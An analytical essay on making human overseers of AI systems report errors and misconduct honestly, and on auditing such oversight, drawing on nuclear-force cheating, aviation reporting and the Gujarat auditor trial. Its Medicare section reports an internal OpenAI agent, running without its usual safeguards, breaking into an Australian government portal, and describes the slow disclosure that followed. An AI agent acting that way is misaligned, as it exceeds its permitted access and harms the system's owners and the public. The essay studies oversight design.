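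The independent board committee that the accord requires could approve the pay, promotion and removal of oversight staff. Every few years it should also compare the careers of staff who recommended delays with the careers of those who did not. With a dozen people the comparison would have little statistical value, but staff will make the same comparison themselves when they decide whether to object to a release.

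## Getting people to report their own errors and others' misconduct

Secretary James told reporters in March 2014 that the cheating at Malmstrom could have gone very differently "if one person had spoken up", according to the Department of Defense transcript. Nobody did for two years. If each of the 100 officers the Air Force implicated had had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 0.6 per cent. The officers therefore probably shared reasons for staying silent.

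Loyalty was one reason officers didn't report the cheating. Colonel Stanley, the wing commander who resigned, blamed "extraordinarily selfish actions" in his farewell letter, which Burns quotes, but Lieutenant General Wilson thought the officers had believed they were helping somebody. If Wilson was right, the cheating was harder to report, because people are more willing to turn in a thief than a friend doing favours. According to Fujii-Takamoto, the investigators suggested that two Air Force teachings had conflicted, "never leave a wingman behind" and "integrity first". Some officers had also learned in training to expect help on tests, so the cheating at Malmstrom may not have looked like misconduct to them.

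Some officers also distrusted the leaders they would have reported to. According to the Observer-Reporter, one crew member told investigators that leaders pretended the cheating was not happening, and another called those leaders "just another generation of cheaters". An officer who believed this would have expected a report to hurt her own reputation and change nothing else.

Most of those who knew had also taken part, so they could not report the cheating without confessing. Half of the first 34 officers came forward only after agents had found answers on a phone. The Department of Defense announced that the Air Force had decertified all 34 and suspended their security clearances, so those who owned up faced the same immediate consequences as those who were caught. The sailor who exposed the cheating at the Navy's training unit in Charleston could report it without confessing. According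 to *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), he told his superiors that someone had offered him answers.

James responded with a campaign on the Air Force's core values, including a service-wide "wingman day" and a review of what its schools taught about them. The campaign may have strengthened some people's resolve, but it did not make the personal consequences of reporting less severe.

### When it pays to stay silent

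Consider again the reviewer who realises on Thursday that an alert she closed on Tuesday was real. Let R be what she will lose if she reports her error, C what she will lose if the lab discovers that she hid it, and p the chance of discovery. If she cares only about sanctions, she will report when

R < pC.

Concealment must therefore cost her more than 1/p times as much as reporting. The table's last column assumes that reporting costs her two weeks' pay.

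| Chance of discovery | Concealment must cost more than | In weeks of pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times as much | 4 |
| 20% | 5 times | 10 |
| 10% | 10 times | 20 |
| 5% | 20 times | 40 |
| 1% | 100 times | 200 |

Cheating at Malmstrom was unlikely to be discovered. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* reports that investigators thought it might never have come to light without the drug inquiry.

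The rule also explains why a harsher penalty for errors can lead people to hide them. Suppose a lab docks a reviewer one week's pay for wrongly closing an alert, however it finds out, and another 12 weeks' pay for hiding the error. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, hiding an error costs her an average of 1.3 weeks' pay (a tenth of 13), so she reports it and loses one week. After a bad incident, the lab doubles the penalty for the error to two weeks. Hiding it now costs an average of 1.4 weeks' pay and reporting it costs two, so she hides it. The lab used to learn of every such error and now learns of about one in ten. Its managers may conclude from the falling count that the tougher penalty has worked.

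The lab could raise the penalty for concealment too, but an employer can rarely do anything worse than dismiss someone. If staff expect to lose their careers over the error itself, no heavier penalty is left for hiding it, and they are better off hiding it unless discovery is certain. Many missileers believed they were in this position.

The rule leaves out conscience. Most people would give up something to avoid living with a hidden mistake, particularly one that might hurt somebody. If that is worth g to the reviewer, she reports when R < pC + g. Suppose the chance of discovery is 1 per cent and being discovered would cost her a year's pay. Her expected loss from concealment is then about half a week's pay. If she would give up a week's pay for a clear conscience, conscience is the stronger motive, and she will report if doing so costs her less than about a week and a half's pay. Reducing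 what staff lose by reporting therefore lets a lab benefit from their honesty, even when it has little chance of catching them.

It also leaves out how people estimate these numbers. Few overseers know the chance of discovery, and they probably judge how much reporting would hurt them by what happened to the last colleague who reported something. A written promise of leniency will do little to reassure them if that colleague was passed over for promotion.

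When someone reports another person's misconduct, R includes lost friendships, and p depends on what everyone else does. Suppose 50 people know about a cheating ring. If each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent, and anyone who expects this has good reason to report first. If each has only a 0.5 per cent chance, the chance of any report falls to 22 per cent, and staying silent looks much safer. Expecting either reports or silence tends to make that outcome more likely, which may be why one early report can matter so much.

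### A formal model of penalties for failed oversight

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) presents a model of human oversight in which expectations are similarly self-fulfilling. The penalties in this model are sums that a company promises its clients, not sanctions on its staff, and the "ceiling" is the largest penalty that courts will enforce.

In the model, a client who buys AI-assisted work, such as an audit or the reading of a scan, can't tell from a good result whether a competent person was ready to catch a bad one. The AI Act's oversight rules don't solve this problem. A provider with real human backup can show it by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because a provider without backup would find the promise too expensive. To compensate the client fully, the payment must be at least 1/θ times the value of the work, where θ is the chance that the client can prove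 a failure. The reporting rule uses the same calculation, but with the chance of discovery instead of the chance of proof.

Failures are harder to prove when the person checking the work uses the same AI model that produced it, because the check may miss the errors the model made. If clients could otherwise prove 85 per cent of failures, but 40 per cent of those would be missed for this reason, the share they can prove, θ, is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. The penalty must then be nearly twice the value of the work.

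Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty that large. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have struck down a contractual penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that a court would count human backup as a legitimate interest, but only where a penalty of the size the market expects courts to enforce could really distinguish good providers from bad ones. If m is that expected size, as a multiple of the client's loss, the next expectation is

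m′ = 1 + λF(m),

where F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough to make that distinction, and λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, because courts there have upheld a default interest rate of four times the standard one.

If the market starts by expecting a multiple of 2, the formula gives 2.4, then 3.1, and soon 4. If it starts at 1.6, the formula gives 1.2 and then 1, which is only compensation. The dividing line between rising and falling multiples is about 1.77. At a multiple of 1, no provider can prove the quality of its oversight by contract, so courts see no such interest to protect, and the multiple stays at 1.

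In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from professional cover, which reduced what providers could credibly promise to pay. In the model, if that sum falls to 1.5 times the value of the work for three periods, the expected multiple drops to 1 and stays there after the cover returns, whereas a one-period gap does no lasting damage. Bauer concludes that a modest backstop during the withdrawal would be worth more than generous cover later.

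A computer has checked the proofs of the model's basic structure, but the legal assumption is untested. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. He took the size of λ from a few legal sources rather than estimating it from data, and the dividing line moves between about 1.6 and 2.2 under other plausible settings. American courts generally allow only compensation, so the higher multiple never arises there. Companies can also write the promise as a price adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty, so the trap should cost them no more than the extra drafting. The model may help someone negotiating an oversight contract, but it gives no guidance on how severely a lab should punish a reviewer.

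### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has the longest experience of making it easy and low-risk for people to report errors. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. They reported it and United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the pilots at TWA.

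The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received around two million reports.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The FAA can still record the violation, and it will waive the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and was the first the FAA had established against the pilot in five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

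Many American airlines also run their own reporting schemes, in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA must agree on how to handle each report. These schemes exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, and deliberate falsification. Such rules would have protected a missileer who misread a checklist but not the ones who shared test answers.

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament gave pilots and air traffic controllers immunity for incidents they reported within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and errors due to alcohol or drugs. It also made breaches of confidentiality punishable. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. In terms of the reporting rule, Denmark lowered R and raised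 C together. The increase shows how few incidents the authorities had been hearing about, but not whether flying became safer.

The number of reported errors is a poor measure of safety. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the better teams to make fewer. The units with more open and better-regarded managers had higher recorded error rates, and she concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but a lab that rewarded its review desks for low error counts could easily reward the most secretive one.

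### Separating honest error from recklessness

The exclusions in these schemes reflect an approach that safety specialists call "just culture". James Reason, the psychologist whose accident model the Malmstrom investigators used, popularised it in the 1990s, and the American engineer and lawyer David Marx turned it into a procedure for hospitals. In Marx's version, managers base their response on the choice a person made, regardless of how much harm followed. They console someone who made an honest slip and fix whatever made the slip likely. They coach someone who drifted into a risky shortcut without seeing the danger, and remove the reason for taking it. They punish someone who took a risk they knew was serious and unjustified.

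When someone makes an error, managers can ask whether a competent colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in that situation. Suppose a reviewer closes a real alert after reading only the AI's summary. If most of her colleagues also read only the summary because each has 200 alerts to clear in a shift, punishing her will not stop the next reviewer from making the same mistake.

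Asking whether a colleague might have done the same works badly for deliberate deception. Half the missileers at Malmstrom were implicated in the cheating, so the answer there would have been that a colleague might well have cheated too. That is a good reason to change the tests, but it doesn't make the cheating an honest error.

Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, objects that the line between error and recklessness is a judgment someone makes, usually after the event, when the danger looks obvious. A manager who wants to protect the company may draw the line so that the blame falls on the reviewer. Who decides is therefore at least as important as how the terms are defined.

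### Officers who certified things they had not done

Some people file false reports mainly because their employer has asked for something impossible, rather than because of mistakes or bad character. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers who taught at the US Army War College, talked to scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, about how they coped with the Army's requirements. An earlier study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a commander who wasted no time could complete only about 86 per cent of the training, but the Army expected commanders to report 100 per cent.

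Participants usually began the discussions by firmly denying that anyone reported falsely. After about 20 minutes, they began to use phrases such as "checking the box" and then gave examples. The most capable member of a nine-man squad took an online course nine times, once for each member. A company on operations delivered its quarterly training on sexual assault by radio, in a single sentence. A captain reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, although he expected them to break down if anyone ordered them to move.

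Headquarters staff knew that the figures were wrong, and some had sent in false ones themselves. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". The reporting rule made it predictable. As War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* points out, an officer who truthfully reported 85 per cent stood out among colleagues who all claimed 100, which could destroy a career. Reporting 100 per cent carried almost no risk, because nobody wanted to check.

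The officers thought they could confine their lies to trivial matters, but they disagreed about what was trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report a weapon fired by accident, while others considered that a serious breach. One captain falsified a report on how close a lieutenant had been to an explosion, so that doctors would not evacuate the lieutenant for a possible brain injury while units were changing over. The captain believed he was protecting his soldiers from being left without a leader.

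The study can't show how common false reporting was, because Wong and Gerras did not sample officers at random or count false reports, and they chose the most vivid examples. Still, officers of several ranks at several bases described the same habits, and an Army War College study had found widespread false reporting as early as 1970.

They recommend that a central authority add up all the requirements and cut them to fit the time available, and that leaders accept reports of 85 per cent compliance. They also want the Army to check minor matters by sampling instead of asking officers to sign for them, so that a signature can be trusted when one is needed.

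AI labs could easily repeat the Army's mistake. A lab that makes reviewers tick a box confirming that they have read the full log for every alert, but gives them only two minutes for each, is teaching them to sign false statements. Before adding a certification, a lab should time the task and check that the total time required fits into a shift. The deadlines in the White House accord will make it tempting to skip this step.

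### Whether leniency weakens accountability

Critics of lenient reporting schemes have a reasonable case. People who can avoid a penalty by filing a report may take less care, and those who expect to be caught may file one just beforehand. The public may also think it wrong that an overseer who let an attack through faces no consequences.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered the first objection in 1994. Suppose a careless employee loses 20 weeks' pay if she is caught hiding an error, and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent. Each error she hides then costs her an average of two weeks' pay. If the employer charges slightly less than that for a reported error, employees will report every error, and they will have almost as much reason to be careful as before because each error still costs them nearly two weeks' pay.

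By the same calculation, the critics are partly right. If people who report their errors go unpunished, the expected penalty for carelessness falls from two weeks' pay to nothing. That matters little for a reviewer who was already trying her best, since a penalty would not have prevented her mistake. It matters more for deliberate acts, where people weigh the consequences beforehand. A lab should therefore not penalize an honest error that someone reports promptly, but it should still penalize someone who confesses to cheating, though less severely than if they had not confessed.

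Evidence from competition law suggests that leniency can strengthen deterrence. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it easier for a company to escape prosecution by being the first to confess to price-fixing. The economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries of cartels rose at first and later fell below their old level, as one would expect if fewer cartels were forming. Companies probably weigh such risks more carefully than tired reviewers do, but members of a cartel, like members of a cheating ring, have to worry that someone else will confess first.

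The public's objection is harder to answer, but when a reviewer misses an attack, the lab can at least take her off alerts until she has retrained.

### Legal protection for people who report AI risks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes many overseers. These employees can take their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly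 updates to the person who made the report, and inform their directors of these reports quarterly.

However, the protection covers only violations of the act and specific, substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A reviewer who reported that colleagues were sharing exam answers would probably be protected only if the sharing also broke the company's published safety framework, which the act requires large developers to follow. The act doesn't protect contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects more people, but mainly when they report something illegal.

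European law covers more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. But the directive doesn't protect reports of lawful conduct that someone considers dangerous, and the AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply yet.

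No federal statute specifically protected AI whistleblowers in May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of security vulnerabilities, and stop companies from using employment contracts to make workers waive these rights. It went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

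The labs' own channels have a mixed history. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. That same month, Anthropic promised its staff a way to anonymously tell its Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches of its policy on severe risks, with a route to the board if the report concerned that officer.

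Anonymity is weak protection on a small team, because managers can often guess who knew about a problem. Staff will also judge reporting channels by what happens to colleagues who use them. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the company's reasons, probably made some overseers more cautious.

### The Medicare breach

Organisations also have reasons to delay bad news. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

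Documents that the government gave to parliament in November make it possible to divide up the delay, using the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach internally but had not told Australia |
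| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from Services Australia to the prime minister's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government knew at the highest level but had not told the public |

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for nearly two-thirds of the time before the email. It found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after another incident in July. A stronger duty to report would not have shortened that period, because OpenAI could not report a breach it hadn't noticed.

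OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

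The evidence does not show that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. Services Australia had not noticed anything in nearly three months, so a company motivated only by sanctions might never have reported it. But a company can always find a reason to investigate for another week, and meanwhile the victim doesn't know that its server has a security hole. Using the public inbox made matters worse, and a company that finds its agent inside a government's systems should telephone someone.

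Australian officials were slow too, and the documents show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. If a company faces a scandal for reporting a breach but nothing for hiding one, the next company may stay silent. Governments should therefore mainly penalize delays in reporting.

SB 53 would probably not have helped. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. European data protection law is a better template. A company must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, and can supply the details in stages. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, OpenAI would have had to send a first notice by about 15 August and could have finished its investigation later.

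### A sample policy

A lab could combine these lessons in a short policy for its overseers:

| What the overseer did | What happens to her | Who looks into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported her own honest error within 24 hours of noticing it | No penalty and no effect on pay or promotion; retraining on full pay if she needs it | Safety investigator |
| Reported a shortcut she had been taking | Coaching, and a review of the workload that encouraged it | Safety investigator |
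| Made an honest error and never noticed it | The same as for an error she reported | Safety investigator |
| Reported someone else's misconduct in good faith, even if mistaken | Full protection from reprisals | Conduct panel examines the alleged misconduct |
| Confessed to cheating or another deliberate breach before she knew of any inquiry | A reduced penalty, normally short of dismissal | Conduct panel |
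| Knowingly hid an error or someone else's cheating | A serious penalty, up to dismissal | Conduct panel |
| Falsified records, or punished or exposed someone who reported | Normally dismissal | Conduct panel, reporting to the board |

The safety investigator's job is to find out what went wrong, and she should not pass what people tell her to their managers. If she suspects a deliberate breach, she would refer the case to the conduct panel, which would gather its own evidence. The panel would have three members: an overseer chosen by fellow overseers, a manager from outside the product business, and someone from outside the company. All three would have to agree before a reported error could become a disciplinary case, much as members of the airline committees must. Complaints about executives or a release decision would go straight to the independent board committee.

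The lab should acknowledge each report within a week and send monthly updates to the person who made it. It should not promise complete secrecy, because it may have to name people to a court or warn someone in immediate danger, and it should state these exceptions in advance. It should list the outside authorities that staff may contact without permission, and give contractors the same rights as employees. Managers should never set a target for the number of reports, high or low.

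When an incident affects someone outside the company, the lab should send a first notice within 72 hours to a named person who can act on it, and confirm that this person has read it. One executive should be responsible for meeting that deadline, and only the board committee should be able to extend it.

These terms don't require harsh penalties. Suppose the lab re-reviews one in ten closed alerts and its re-reviewers catch nine in ten of the mistakes. A hidden error then has a 9 per cent chance of being found. If reporting an error means only some paperwork and embarrassment, which a reviewer might give up a day's pay to avoid, the penalty for concealing it has to be worth a little over 11 days' pay to deter her. If reporting would lose her a promotion worth a year's pay, the penalty would have to exceed 11 years' pay, which no lab can credibly threaten.

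## Inspecting and auditing the oversight programme

A lab also has to find out whether its programme for overseers works as a whole, and that evaluation can turn perverse too.

In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections, exercises and rehearsals for inspections. They took up more than 100 days of the year and 293 days of senior officers' time. At Bangor, in Washington state, outside agencies inspected the unit that maintains the Navy's submarine missiles 100 times in a year. The Welch–Harvey review of June 2014, which reported these figures, concluded that a system meant to help units do their job had degenerated into "inspection is the mission".

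### How inspections took over

The Air Force tightened its inspections after the weapons-handling failures of 2007 and 2008, which ended several commanders' careers and led the service's civilian and military heads to resign. The reviewers thought the tightening was necessary because it fixed broken procedures. But it also made commanders fear a failed inspection more than a badly prepared unit. When a unit failed, headquarters sent more inspectors, which left a unit already short of experienced people with even less time to train.

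The standard was also unrealistic. If inspectors watch 100 tasks and competent staff do each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 per cent. One person's mistake could cause a whole wing to fail. Most units still passed, probably because inspectors forgave many slips and units prepared so heavily. Headquarters learns little about how a unit performs on an ordinary day by inspecting it after so much rehearsal.

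By 2014 the Defense Department had already dropped most of the unnecessary record checks from the Personnel Reliability Program, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped doing this defensive paperwork.

Outside scrutiny distorted the exams. Sailors told the reviewers that outside organisations would call the exam programme too easy if too many people passed. They believed that examiners adjusted the tests to produce a certain average by including obscure questions and testing procedures that nobody should carry out from memory. Sailors who studied harder therefore got harder and less relevant tests. The reviewers found similar problems in the Air Force.

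The review relied mostly on conversations with staff, and people rarely like being inspected. It also could not measure how many accidents the inspections prevented. But the counts from Minot and Bangor don't depend on anyone's opinion, and none of the inspectors who visited Malmstrom during two years of cheating noticed it.

### A favourable report during the cheating

An outside review also missed the cheating. In April 2013, when officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers for about 17 months, a panel of experts who advise the Defense Department reported that the nuclear force was professional and disciplined. The panel's chairman was Larry Welch, the retired general who co-led the much harsher review a year later. General Mark Welsh, the head of the Air Force, emailed other generals that Welch's briefing had given him no reason to suspect "a larger, hidden problem", according to Burns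 (2014), in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*.

The panel's report was less positive than the email. It listed "enduring issues" and noted that staff were still waiting for more visible support. A spokeswoman for Welsh later said he had understood it to be mainly about organisation, not about personnel and attitudes. But there were already signs of trouble that same month, when the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot and an officer wrote that the unit there was suffering from "rot".

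The panel may have missed the problem partly because it was following up its own work. It had investigated the 2007 incident and returned in 2011 and 2013 to see what had improved. One improvement it reported was in the inspection system, but 14 months later Welch's second review described that system as an obstacle. Both findings may be correct, because inspectors can become more thorough while units increasingly work to please them. A reviewer with a list of old faults will mostly notice whether someone has fixed them. A lab should therefore change its reviewers every few years and let the new ones inspect the programme before they read the list of old faults.

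### From checking files to asking questions

After 2014, inspectors of the reliability programme began their inspections with questions and scenarios instead of personnel files. For example, an inspector might ask a clinic nurse what she would do if a missileer mentioned getting strong painkillers from an off-base dentist. Her answer would show whether she understands the purpose of the rule, which an inspector could not learn from a well-kept file.

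Scenarios also have a weakness, because people can know the right answer and not act on it. Most officers at Malmstrom could presumably have told an inspector what to do if a colleague texted them test answers. GAO reported in 2017 that Air Force inspectors opened files only if the answers showed that staff didn't know the procedure. Navy inspectors also checked a sample of the health records of people the Navy had recently certified or reinstated. The Navy's method is safer, and a lab could copy it. An inspector could ask a reviewer to talk through an unfamiliar alert, then look at how the desk had closed 50 similar ones.

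The Defense Department also reduced duplication. Inspectors from its Defense Threat Reduction Agency used to join some of the services' inspections, and a typical team at an Air Force wing could number 90 people. The agency now checks the services' inspectors instead of inspecting the units alongside them.

The Welch–Harvey review also proposed that inspectors report on whether headquarters supported the unit and which headquarters demands got in the way. This would suit a lab well. If a review desk misses real problems because each person has 200 alerts to clear in a shift, inspectors who examine only the desk will blame the wrong people.

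### What became of the 2014 recommendations

The Defense Department identified 175 recommendations in the two 2014 reviews and a memorandum from the head of US Strategic Command, which would direct a nuclear war. It divided them into 247 actions because some applied to more than one service. GAO followed their progress and in 2016 judged the department's tracking process generally sound. Officials told GAO that they would need about three years to see measurable improvement, and 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and find out whether they had worked.

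The department had closed 77 actions by April 2017, 156 by March 2020 and 165, or two-thirds of the total, by May 2021. GAO's series of audits ends in 2021 because Congress had asked for them only up to that year.

These totals are the department's own assessment. A group of its senior officials decided which actions to close, and from December 2016 the services analysed much of their own work. As with alerts on a review desk, closing an item doesn't prove that the problem is solved. In 2017, officials working on a separate list of 13 recommendations about nuclear communications warned GAO that people might choose easy measures and close items quickly without addressing the causes. By 2021, officials had proposed closing four of the 13 although some of the problems remained, on the grounds that permanent arrangements now existed to work on them.

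The department tracked its progress with process measures, such as whether a service had finished a study, and outcome measures, such as whether more people stayed in the job. By 2017 its tracking system contained 389 measures and 370 milestones. But for many of the actions on personnel and morale, an important outcome measure was a survey that commanders use to find problems in their own units. GAO found in 2021 that this survey had no category for morale before 2020, that its questions kept changing, and that one person could submit several responses.

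On average, only 37 per cent of Air Force staff responded. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents said morale was good. Even if every respondent was honest, the figure for the whole force could be anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent, depending on what the non-respondents thought.

Nobody had checked whether the measures were still suitable. The department also abandoned a dashboard for long-term problems, including culture, because the data would cost too much. In 2018 GAO had asked it to define how its senior oversight group would work with other bodies. The department agreed and partly complied, but in January 2021 it replaced the group with a new one that had the same gap and had still not met by August. GAO could publish these findings but had no power to make the department act.

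It is therefore unclear whether the culture changed. GAO heard some favourable comments from guards and from officials at one wing, but these do not measure the whole force. One later case is discouraging. As with the cheating at Malmstrom, the Air Force discovered by accident in 2016 that a group of airmen at F.E. Warren, many of them guards, had been using LSD off duty. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that investigators found the group because one airman slipped up on social media, and that the Air Force disciplined 14 of them.

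### The Gujarat trial

Unlike the nuclear inspectors, commercial auditors usually depend for their income on the organisations they inspect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the best evidence on how much this matters, which comes from factories in India.

From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

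The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new auditing system, which ran for two years. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory could not reward a favourable report or punish an unfavourable one. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

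Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

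The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its results also depended on a regulator that could close a factory, since honest readings alone would have given the owners little reason to clean up.

More frequent inspections had much less effect. In a second experiment on the same factories, published in 2018, the four researchers doubled the rate of government inspections for a random half, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was already inspecting the worst polluters, so the extra, randomly assigned inspections mostly reached less serious cases. The Air Force had also relied on more inspections after 2007.

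### Who will audit the AI companies

The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord leaves them in roughly the position of Gujarat's factories before the trial:

| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat's new system | The accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The regulator, at random | The company |
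| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Not specified, so presumably the company |
| Who re-checks the work | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Not specified |
| Who can act on a bad report | The regulator | The regulator | The company and its board committee |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or even assess controls it had helped design, and the company would still have kept its promise. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this kind of assessment, as the article discloses.

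Other firms that commented have a similar interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Duggan is a partner at EY, which sells audits and consulting, and her *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026) advises directors on how to strengthen their oversight. All three firms could gain work if the accord leads to a large market for audits.

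Their criticism of the accord is still fair, because anyone can check that the text lacks the definitions. Their interest matters more when they propose remedies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks. These would all help, but strict qualifications would also protect established firms from new competitors. Her list omits the main change in Gujarat, which stopped clients from choosing and paying their auditors.

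Before the accord, Anthropic chose its own outside safety evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, according to an Engadget report summarised by the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) in *Accenture as an AI referee?*. The evaluators are supposed to be able to watch models during training and speak directly to employees, which is unusually good access. The two companies plan to put at least $1 billion into the work over five years, but they had not yet settled its scope or how the evaluators would report. Accenture also has a large business helping clients use Claude, and in December 2025 the companies announced that about 30,000 of its staff would be trained on the model. An evaluator in that position could lose much more than an audit fee if its findings delayed a release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful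 oversight.

American accounting has dealt with similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created a board to inspect the auditors, because even experienced auditors with detailed rules need someone to check their work. In 2023 the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it examined. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

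The White House task force would be an obvious body to set up something similar for AI. Stan reports that its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. From 2017 to 2020, Clayton ran the agency that supervises the accounting board. But the government is also a customer of these companies, so it would be better for an independent fund to pay the auditors. Each company could pay a fixed share into the fund, which could choose the company's auditor by lot from qualified firms that have no other business with it. Even with only four or five such firms, an auditor could not win the next contract by pleasing the client.

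The fund should also pay a second team to re-check some of the work. Suppose an auditor leaves five serious faults out of its report on one company. If the second team repeats a random fifth of the checks at all six companies, it has a 67 per cent chance of coming across at least one of the five. If it instead repeats the whole audit at one randomly chosen company, which takes about the same amount of work, it has only a 17 per cent chance of picking the company with the faults. The second team should also keep some extra time for anything that looks suspicious, since Gujarat's inspectors achieved more when they could choose where to go.

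No such fund exists, and the companies have less than a month. In the meantime, a company could let its independent board committee choose the auditor and offer a single term of several years at a fixed fee. With no renewal and no other work from the company, the auditor would have little to gain from a favourable report. The contract should let the auditor publish its main findings and say what it was not allowed to examine.

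### What the auditors should see

Auditors will probably concentrate on the technical controls, and the accord doesn't require them to look at the people who operate those controls. To judge an oversight programme, they would need to:

- plant test cases without telling the desk or its managers;
- draw their own random sample of closed alerts, with the full logs;
- interview overseers in private, including some who have left;
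- see how many people reported errors, stood down or failed a test, without their names;
- see the board committee's comparison of the careers of staff who did and did not recommend delays.

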